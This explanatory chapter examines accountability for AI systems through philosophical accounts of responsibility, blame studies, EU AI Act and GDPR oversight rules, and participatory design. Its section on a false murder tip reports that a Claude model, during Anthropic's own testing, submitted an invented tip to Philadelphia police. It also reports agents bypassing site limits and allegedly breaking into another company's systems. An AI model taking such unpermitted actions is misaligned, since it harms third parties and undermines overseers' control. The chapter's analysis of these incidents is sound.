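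The chatbot cannot supply this account. The caseworker can ask it why it wrote "60 days", but Passi and Singh warn that a model's after-the-fact explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect. The council needs to know what people did. Even if no engineer can trace the number 60 through the model, the firm can say whether it tested its software on long rulebooks and, if not, why it released the software anyway.

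### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss, Benjamin Laufer and Nissenbaum revised them for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). All four barriers apply to the case of the pensioner's letter.

The barrier of many hands arises because teams build software, and a harm may come from their combined work. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, the manufacturer had removed hardware safety locks found in earlier models, the error messages were cryptic, and the company was slow to believe the hospitals. Machine learning involves still more people. Some collect or label data, and others publish software tools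 or trained models. They often work for organisations that have no contact with one another, so the people who trained the model in the example may never have heard of the city.

Bugs become a barrier to accountability when developers treat them as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues pointed out that machine learning makes this excuse more persuasive. A developer can say that a model with 95% accuracy is working as intended when it gets one case in 20 wrong. Chatbot makers similarly warn users that the system can make mistakes. But a company that can predict an error can also prepare for it, and the fact that every model makes errors does not excuse failing to do so. If the software firm knows that some letters will contain a false deadline, it can have ordinary code insert the date from a fixed list.

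A chatbot cannot compensate the person harmed or be dismissed for its mistake. The developer can retrain it, but people make that decision, and they can be asked why they did not make it earlier. Blaming the machine is nevertheless a familiar excuse. A clerk tells a customer that "the computer" lost the order, and when the system uses machine learning, people blame "the algorithm". The excuse is more tempting with a chatbot because it writes in the first person and can produce a fluent apology.

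Nissenbaum called the last barrier ownership without liability. Software companies claimed full property rights over their programs but used their licences to disclaim responsibility for defects. Cooper and colleagues saw the same combination in companies that sell machine learning. In the example, the developer's terms might require its customers to have a person check the output. The firm could pass this duty on to the city in its contract, and the city could use a staff rule to pass it on to the caseworker, who has nobody to pass it to. Utah blocked the first step of such a chain when it barred Nolla Health from using its terms of service to limit its liability for its prescribing software.

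Nissenbaum recommended explicit standards of care for software. For some kinds of software, she also recommended strict liability, which would make producers pay for harm without proof of fault. Strict liability gives a company a reason to prevent errors, but the company can treat the payments as a cost of doing business and never explain its actions. She therefore insisted on distinguishing liability from accountability.

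### Somebody else's module

Software developers divide large programs into modules, parts that other people can use without knowing how they work. A team that writes a speech recogniser can offer it to hospitals, banks and toy makers. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects to study how this practice affects responsibility (*Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, 2023).

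The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their power, ability or job. People who built general-purpose parts could say that harm depended on how customers used them, while people who assembled products could say that the faults lay in parts they had not built. Both claims can be true, which makes the pattern hard to change. In the example, the engineer who trained the model cannot foresee a benefit letter in one city, and the firm that wrote the letter software cannot inspect the training data.

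Widder and Nafus thought that guidelines made this worse by assuming that a developer could see and control the whole system. They preferred Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability", in which people start from their own position and their actual relationships. The model's developer could tell the firm what happens when a file is too long, and the firm could ask the city how long its rulebook is, without either having to understand the entire chain. The interviews show how engineers talk about responsibility, but cannot show how much harm results from it or whether Suchman's approach would reduce that harm.

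### Is there a responsibility gap?

When many people contribute to a system, it is difficult to find those responsible for the harm it causes. The philosopher Andreas Matthias went further in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that sometimes nobody is responsible. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does. Matthias concluded that society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

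Most of today's language models do not fit his description exactly, because they do not keep learning from each user after release. They are still hard to predict, since their output depends on wording and documents that the developer never sees. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) describe the result as a mismatch between assigned responsibility and control. Developers cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions, users cannot fully control it, and organisations struggle to trace decisions afterwards.

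Later work splits Matthias's responsibility gap into four. There may be nobody to blame (a culpability gap), nobody who can explain the harm to those it affected (a moral-accountability gap), no official who can explain it to the public (a public-accountability gap), or nobody who recognises a duty to prevent it (an active-responsibility gap). Matthias's argument mainly concerns blame. If the software firm tested its product thoroughly and could not have foreseen the deadline error, it may deserve no blame, but it can still tell the pensioner what it tested and why it thought that was enough.

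Baum and colleagues defend what they call strict moral answerability, a duty to answer for harm regardless of fault. For example, the research-group leader whose agent turned away students may have written careful instructions and done nothing wrong. The agent's unpredictability might excuse her from blame, but she must still answer to the students because she chose to use the agent and had the opportunity to take precautions.

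One objection is that this leaves too much to luck. Two group leaders could write identical instructions, and only the one whose agent happened to turn students away would have anything to answer for. Baum and colleagues discuss this problem as moral luck. It would be serious if answering meant punishment, but it is much less so if answering means explaining what happened and changing the instructions. Answerability is also weak in practice, because the students know who owes them an explanation but have no way to obtain one if the leader refuses.

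Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The leader may have left something out of her instructions, the software may have turned a good instruction into a bad rule, the agent may have broken the rule, or nobody may have read the agent's records. Each failure gives an investigator a different place to look for responsibility, which is more useful than asking whether "the AI" or "the human" was at fault.

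### The moral crumple zone

When nobody clearly deserves the blame, it can fall on the person closest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation and the company behind it.

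One of her original cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control-room indicator showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Believing that the reactor held too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Their actions made the accident worse, but the designers had given them an indicator that did not show the valve's position.

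Elish's other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew did not recognise what was happening in time. Much of the public discussion centred on the pilots' mistakes. Elish stressed that automation had taken away the pilots' practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation.

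An operator who bears too much of the blame for a system's failure may still be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its failure to guard against drivers losing attention, which is predictable in such a dull job. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, the only criminal penalty for a failure that the company had helped to create.

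Whether a person should answer for the harm depends on how much control they had. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1499*, a lawyer reportedly used Claude to draft a court motion and filed it with quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. The lawyer apologised to the judge, and the firm promised safeguards and training. The lawyer was not a crumple zone, because a lawyer can look up every quotation before filing. The caseworker with 30 letters an hour had no time to check every deadline, so reprimanding her would protect whoever set the quota.

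### Who gets the credit and the blame?

Experiments suggest that the public does tend to blame the person. Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to allocate blame for imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020) reports that when only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation. In the case of the pensioner's letter, both erred, since the software made a mistake and the caseworker missed it.

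*Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023), by Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues, argues that people who use a language model may deserve less credit for a good text, because they put in less effort and skill, yet remain to blame for a harmful one. A later study by the same team, *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), tested public opinion in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. In it, 1,802 people judged someone who had produced a helpful or harmful text with an ordinary language model, with a model trained further on that person's own writing, or without AI.

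Participants generally gave the user more credit for a helpful text when the model had learned from the user's own work. This training made no significant difference to blame for a harmful text, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for a harmful text written with either kind of model than for one written without AI, perhaps because using AI seemed careless in itself.

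*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers about writing with a partner. The workers gave an AI partner less credit than a human one for the same contribution. If managers think the same way, a worker could keep most of the credit for good AI-assisted work as well as the blame for bad work. However, the surveys asked about different things, and an employee's standing depends on more than one piece of writing.

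*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found that participants blamed an AI system about as much as a person who did the same task. In its two experiments, with 200 participants each, a human or an AI system decided or advised on bail. Participants saw the person as having more duties, both at the time and for the future, but expected a justification from either. For an AI system, the people who built or used it have to meet that expectation. All these studies used imaginary cases and gave participants no power to impose consequences, so they measured opinions about blame and did not test whether anyone could be made to answer.

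### The false murder tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a tip it had invented about an unsolved murder. The message said that the writer recalled a person "matching the description" near the street where the murder happened. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the model make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms.

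Anthropic has to answer, because it built the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test. Many people were involved, but all belonged to one organisation, and there was no separate software firm or customer to blame. This makes the case simpler than that of the pensioner's letter, and a good test of whether accountability works when the actor is easy to identify.

The police department acted as a forum. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that department officials met Anthropic's representatives, and the department passed judgement in public. The company also briefed the White House, because some of the other incidents it had found involved government websites. The press and the public are a weaker forum for those incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) omits the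 organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. These are good reasons, but the omissions leave outsiders dependent on Anthropic's own judgement that the cases had minimal impact.

Anthropic attributed the incident to the gap in the instructions, which in Baum and colleagues' terms is a failure of specification. There may also have been a failure of compliance, because a false witness statement in a murder case could reasonably count as destructive. Either way, it would be hard to argue that there was a responsibility gap. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted this message, but many web pages contain forms, and an agent told to perform tasks on random pages will sooner or later fill one in. The company could have blocked submissions or used copies of the pages.

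The police objected to the delay as well as the tip, and called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The first delay was a failure of inspection, since nobody had noticed what the agent had done, but during the second Anthropic knew of the mistake and was choosing when to tell the victim. A reporting deadline would shorten only the second delay, because a company cannot report an incident it has not found.

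Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely, and Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Losing web access hampers a company that tests web agents, but Anthropic imposed the restriction on itself and can presumably lift it. The police demanded stronger safeguards, but the coverage by ABC News and Fortune mentions no fine, charge or lawsuit over the tip. Bad publicity counts as a consequence on Bovens's definition, so Anthropic did face one, but neither the police nor the city had imposed it.

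Criminal law shows why the usual consequences are hard to apply. In Pennsylvania, a person who pretends to give the police information about a crime, knowing that they have none, commits an offence. No person at Anthropic knew that the model was sending a tip, and the model is not a person. A civil suit does not always require such knowledge. According to ABC News, another incident that summer led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, whose agents allegedly broke into Hugging Face's systems. The lawyer with the false quotations faced a more powerful forum than Anthropic did, because a judge can penalise the lawyers who appear in her court.

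The tip did little harm because it never reached detectives. Police records listed it as spam, for reasons officials did not explain. If it had reached detectives, they could have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person. Anthropic's conduct would have been the same either way, and the case for making it explain that conduct would have been just as strong.

### Can a duty be shared without disappearing?

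Passi and Singh use Elish's idea to argue against leaving oversight to the user. They cite OpenAI, which told users "you're always in control" when it announced an agent for ChatGPT. In their view, users have only as much control as others give them, because builders decide what users can see and restrict, and the organisations that deploy agents decide how much time, training and authority their staff have. Passi and Singh therefore want builders and deployers to share the duty of oversight, each with separate tasks.

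Builders should let users click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it, and should explain what each setting does. They should also fit the information to the user, giving detailed records to an expert on a high-stakes task and simple alerts to a beginner. Before adopting an agent, deployers should secure certain rights, including an independent assessment and access to the relevant records after an incident. They should decide in advance what counts as an incident, and include cases where an agent used a wrong method but no security breach occurred.

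In the case of the letter, these rights would mean that the software firm had to keep its records and show them to the city. The head of the office could then find out that the last page of the rulebook never reached the model. Without those records, she could tell the council only that the letter was wrong, and the caseworker would be the easiest person to blame.

When a duty is shared along a chain, each party may leave it to the others. The engineers in Widder and Nafus's study worked in such a chain, and many of them thought the duty was somebody else's. Suppose the developer, the firm and the city each check the chatbot for wrong deadlines, and each independently catches 80% of them. Only 0.8% get past all three. But if each relies on the other two and catches only 20%, then 51% get through, far more than the 20% that one careful checker would miss. Each of the three has to catch at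 least 42% to match that one checker. In practice they would need to catch more, because their checks are unlikely to be independent. For example, all three might test the chatbot with the same short rulebook.

This argument counts more against vague sharing than against sharing itself. The city cannot inspect the model's training and the developer cannot give the caseworker more time, so making either solely responsible would leave some causes of harm unaddressed. A contract could require the firm to test that every letter contains the right deadline and report the results to the city. The head of the office could have a sample of letters checked each month and report to the council. One party would then be responsible for each task and would report on it to one body. Sharing responsibility also does not have to reduce anyone's blame, since two people who each ignored a warning can both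 be fully to blame.

Mao and colleagues propose a way to find unassigned duties before a system goes into use. Analysts compare what the software does with the roles of the people around it, look for points where nobody has both the knowledge and the control to answer for the outcome, and write a requirement for each. In a user study, experts scored the resulting documents higher on average than documents from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. Most participants were students, and nobody has tried the method on a real industrial project. The method also cannot give a forum the power to act on the documents.

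Passi and Singh's proposal is weakest where the parties are unequal. A small city may have little chance of making a large developer open its records, and a person who uses an agent at home has no deployer to negotiate for them. The pensioner is in the worst position because she has no contract with any of the companies and cannot know which of them caused the error. She should be able to complain to the city, which made the decision, and get a full answer and a remedy there. The city can then pursue the software firm, and the firm can pursue the developer, so the work of tracing the fault falls to the organisations that chose one another as suppliers.

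## What does the law require of human overseers?

The EU's AI Act places oversight duties on the organisations around the caseworker at the benefit office, not on the caseworker herself. Under Article 14, the software firm (the "provider") must design a "high-risk" system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 26, the office (the "deployer") must assign oversight to suitable people. Neither article specifies how many errors an overseer has to catch.

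Under Article 14, the firm must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

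For the caseworker, this could mean the firm warns her that the agent confuses income before and after tax, and shows her which figure it used.

The duty on automation bias in Article 14 only requires the firm to enable the overseer to stay aware that she may rely on the agent too much. A notice on the screen might satisfy this duty even if she went on signing wrong letters. The article does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output.

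The firm can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the office to carry out, or do both. Article 26 obliges the office to follow the firm's instructions. If they require a person to check every draft against the income records, a quota of 30 letters an hour would be hard to defend. If they require only that a person approve each letter, the same quota might be lawful.

The office's overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support could reasonably include enough time to check, but Article 26 does not mention time or workload, and it leaves the office free to organise its own staff. The office must also monitor the agent and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the office has reason to believe the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and inform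 the firm and the authorities. According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to assume that an organisation chart proves they have assigned oversight.

In remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a station's camera footage to a watchlist, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each of them accepted 70% of false matches and their judgements were independent, 49% of false matches would still get through. The share would probably be higher in practice, because both people see the same picture and the same suggested name. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this rule where it considers the rule disproportionate.

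### When is a generative system high-risk?

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to systems that are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under EU product law. The second applies to systems intended for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and migration. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples.

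The high-risk category depends on a system's purpose, not on whether it generates text. An agent that assesses claims for essential public benefits falls in the same category as an older program that scores them. A coding agent normally has no listed purpose, so Article 14 does not cover the hundreds of permission prompts that programmers approve.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines for comment, more than three months after the Act's deadline for final ones. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertisements showed recruiters using the chatbot. DLA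 Piper (2026), a law firm, reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it may set a high bar. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The office could also take on the firm's duties if it changed the intended purpose of a general chatbot that was not high-risk, for example by setting it up to assess benefit claims. The law could then treat the office as the provider and require it to meet Article 14 itself.

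A system with a listed purpose can still be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions. The European Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly. Applied to the benefit office, its draft gives roughly these results:

| What the system does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts incoming forms into fixed folders | No | A narrow procedural task |
| Shows the caseworker the relevant legal provisions | No | Preparatory, because it does not assess the case |
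| Flags finished decisions that depart from past practice, for a person to review | No | It detects patterns and proposes no outcome |
| Recommends refusal, which a caseworker then signs | Yes | A specific recommendation can decide the case |
| Links sorting, checking and drafting agents that together shape the decision | Yes | The parts count as one system |
| Predicts from personal data which applicants are unreliable | Yes | Profiling rules out every exemption |

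The office could not make its agent low-risk by adding a person to approve the letters. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not change a system's purpose and can only help to show that the system's own task is minor.

The exemptions also leave some serious harms outside the high-risk rules. The pensioner missed her chance to appeal because the chatbot's letter gave her the wrong deadline. The rules may well not cover this case, because the chatbot only worded the refusal and did not influence the decision.

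### Duties that do not yet apply

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not yet apply, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, with a use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

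Stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A benefit office that bought its agent in 2026 and left it unchanged could therefore use it until August 2030 before Article 14 applied.

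The same regulation relaxed a more general duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Article 26 will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk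 systems and that the delay has only given the EU more time.

A draft European standard on oversight appeared in August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from the German standards body DIN, covers later review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on reaction time, overload and cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness of that bias required by Article 14.

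AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, has issued practical recommendations on oversight to use until the standards are ready. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) is a draft of international guidance on the same subject, but only harmonised European standards carry the presumption of compliance. In May the Commission was still planning its own guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

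### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and does not depend on the high-risk list. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

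According to 2018 guidelines from EU data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 through token human approval. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A caseworker with half a minute per letter could hardly do that. A meaningful human decision takes a case out of Article 22, but a high-risk system under the AI Act stays high-risk however good its overseer is.

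In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice applied Article 22 to the credit scoring that precedes a lender's decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. When an applicant who had been refused a loan asked about their score, the agency outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost every case.

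The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score it had not calculated. The agency could explain the score but would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

By the same reasoning, a recommendation from an outside firm's benefit agent might count as a decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. A court would have to extend the ruling, which concerned private contracts, and would have no set percentage for how often caseworkers must follow the recommendations. Frequent agreement also doesn't prove that caseworkers are deferring to the agent, because even a careful caseworker will approve nearly every recommendation if nearly all of them are right. An office that never tests its caseworkers on wrong recommendations would find it hard to show that a person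 is making the decision.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that better wording would make these rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 does. Others emphasise that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. A third group requires human involvement to be meaningful, which can mean that people must understand the algorithm, be able to override it and avoid relying on it too much.

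Green thinks all three policies fail because people cannot reliably do what the policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy with a superficial check, and it ignores how strongly an algorithm can influence the official who formally decides. Discretion helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad, and studies have found that they often override algorithms in the wrong cases or in biased ways. Requirements for meaningful involvement rely on remedies such as explanations and training, which had not reliably stopped people from following bad advice.

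Ineffective oversight can also be worse than none. Green argues that promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because it gives the public a false sense of security. It can also make the official a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for failures of the agency and the vendor.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. If the benefit office could not show that its caseworkers catch the agent's mistakes, it would have to find another safeguard or not use the agent.

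This would stop an office from treating a signature as proof of safety, but it could also preserve a bad process, because nobody asks the office to prove that caseworkers work well without an agent. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse eight applicants in 100 on their own and four in 100 with the agent. Applicants would be better off with the agent even if oversight caught almost none of those four errors. The agency's justification should therefore include the error rate of the existing process and any new kinds of error the agent introduces.

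### Can oversight duties be repaired?

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that overseers are unreliable and wants to design institutions to allow for this. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) borrows from democracies, which limit the damage that fallible or self-interested officials can do. Laux derives six principles from this, including having several people decide together. He also criticises the AI Act for giving little guidance on how to make oversight effective. His approach addresses the objection that the law expects too much of one person, but several overseers can still miss the same errors.

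Baum and colleagues, including Laux, would change when oversight happens. They draw on Thomas Sheridan's account, in which a supervisor plans a task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Because monitoring is the hardest of these to sustain, they would rely more on written instructions beforehand and inspection afterwards, which they argue fits Article 14. Their reading is plausible, since someone can set limits and inspect records between tasks during the period a system is in use. But Article 14 also requires that the overseer can monitor the system and stop it, so written instructions could only supplement live oversight.

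Other researchers would keep the oversight duty and test whether overseers can meet it. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight can help identify what an overseer lacks, and Langer and colleagues have proposed testing overseers where a checklist gives no clear answer. Experiments offer some support for this approach. In Hossain and colleagues' trial, a more informative approval screen more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved, but they still approved about one in four.

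Green and the reformers would both accept oversight that evidence supports, but they disagree about what should happen while that evidence is missing. Green would keep the system out of use. The AI Act lets a provider put a system on the market with oversight measures that nobody has tested on real overseers, if the measures meet the Act's general wording. Green's rule is better for a decision such as refusing heating money, where a pensioner may suffer before anyone corrects the mistake. For a low-stakes use, it could do more harm than the errors it prevents.

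### Which duties can anyone test?

Experiments bear on most of the abilities in Article 14, though none of them tested legal compliance.

| Ability | What experiments found | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and detect faults | Programmers fixed 39% of silent defects in an agent's code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | No required detection rate; needs a trial with known errors |
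| Remain aware of automation bias | The same programmers knew that the supplied checks were incomplete | Training records, which do not show whether people resist the bias |
| Interpret output correctly | Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike (Kim and colleagues) | No agreed measure |
| Disregard, override or reverse output | 13.6% of testers refused a planted dangerous command (Anthropic) | Whether the option works, but not whether people use it when they should |
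| Stop the system safely | Little direct evidence on whether people stop agents in time | Whether the system halts, and how fast |

Only the last two abilities rely on system controls that are easy to test. For example, an inspector can reject a draft and see whether it stays unsent. Detecting faults, resisting automation bias and interpreting output depend on the person, and the Act sets no test or pass mark for them. Nor does it set one for the competence and support that Article 26 requires. Authority is easier to examine, because an inspector can look at what happened the last time a caseworker rejected a draft.

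The draft standard's clause on automation bias could fill part of this gap if the final version requires trials with real overseers and errors planted among correct drafts. The trials would need to run at the pace of an ordinary working day. A provider could truthfully report that overseers catch 80% of errors with eight minutes per letter, but that figure would be a poor guide to how many they catch in an office that allows two minutes.

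## What say do affected people have?

The pensioner who missed her appeal deadline had no part in choosing the chatbot that wrote her letter. The city had already decided to buy it, defined what it should do well and set out how staff would check its work. People affected by an AI system can have a say at each of these stages and through an appeal afterwards. They may have more power at one stage than at another. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a scale that runs from consulting people, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. The table reduces this scale to three degrees of power.

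| Stage | Consultation | Shared design | Decision power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | The city surveys pensioners about its plan | Pensioners and officials write the case for and against it together | A pensioners' panel can veto the purchase |
| What to optimise | Pensioners say whether wrong refusals are worse than delays | They draft the rule for weighing the two with the software firm | Their vote sets the rule |
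| How to deploy | They comment on sample letters | They help choose which letters a person must check | They can suspend the system |
| How to appeal | They fill in a feedback form | They help design the appeals process | A panel that includes pensioners can overturn refusals |

A veto gives affected people more say than a survey, which the city can ignore. But power at one stage may not extend to others. For example, a pensioner who can overturn a refusal still cannot stop the city from buying the same software again.

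### How much power do participants get?

Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them. Most projects only consulted people. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example by choosing what information it used. None let them rule out AI altogether. Project leads picked the participants in 74 of the projects. Of the 68 that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

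The way the researchers built the sample partly explains why they found no project that let people reject AI. If participants had turned down a system at the start, there would probably have been no paper about designing it. The sampling is less able to explain the other figures. Interviewees blamed short deadlines, company targets and lack of money, and one admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

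Some projects used stand-ins, such as teachers who spoke for children. Others trained a model on people's choices and used it to represent them. This saves people from voting on every decision, but their views can change. One interviewee found that many participants' priorities had changed by the end of the process.

### Models that vote on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) used such models to give people direct influence over what an algorithm optimised. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations, often because they were convenient choices. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers,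 so the researchers asked the people involved how to balance the two.

There were 23 participants (counting a couple as one) from four groups: staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. The process had five steps.

1. The researchers selected eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since an organisation's last donation.
2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose who should get the food. From these choices, software learned how much weight the participant gave each factor. It scored a recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results.
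3. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. The 15 who completed every session then compared the two models, and ten preferred the learned one. On 50 new pairs, the learned models predicted people's choices 83% of the time on average, and the written rules 78%.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and the software combined the rankings by a method called the Borda count.
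5. A dispatcher saw the top twelve, with each group's average ranking, and made the final choice.

In a Borda count with three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Suppose a staff member's model ranks a nearby pantry first, one in a poor district second and a third pantry last. A recipient organisation's model ranks the one in the poor district first, the third pantry second and the nearby one last. The pantry in the poor district wins with three points, while the nearby pantry gets two and the third gets one.

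All but one of the participants thought a group's influence should depend on its role, and on average they gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With three staff members and eight recipient organisations, each staff member had about five times the vote of each recipient organisation. Under these weights, the nearby pantry in the example wins by ten points to seven. How votes are divided can therefore matter as much as asking people what they want.

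The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. *WeBuildAI* compares the results with what dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality (Gini index, from 0 for equal shares to 100) | 68 | 42 |
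| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Participation may not explain all of this improvement. Choosing recipients at random produced even less inequality, with a Gini index of 32, so part of the gain came from breaking the dispatchers' habits. Unlike random choice, however, the participants' algorithm favoured poorer areas. The study did not test an algorithm designed by staff alone, which might have done equally well. The simulation also cannot show which recommendations dispatchers would have followed.

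Participants said the process made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in it. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after she saw that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. A staff member learned that volunteers cared less about short drives than she had assumed.

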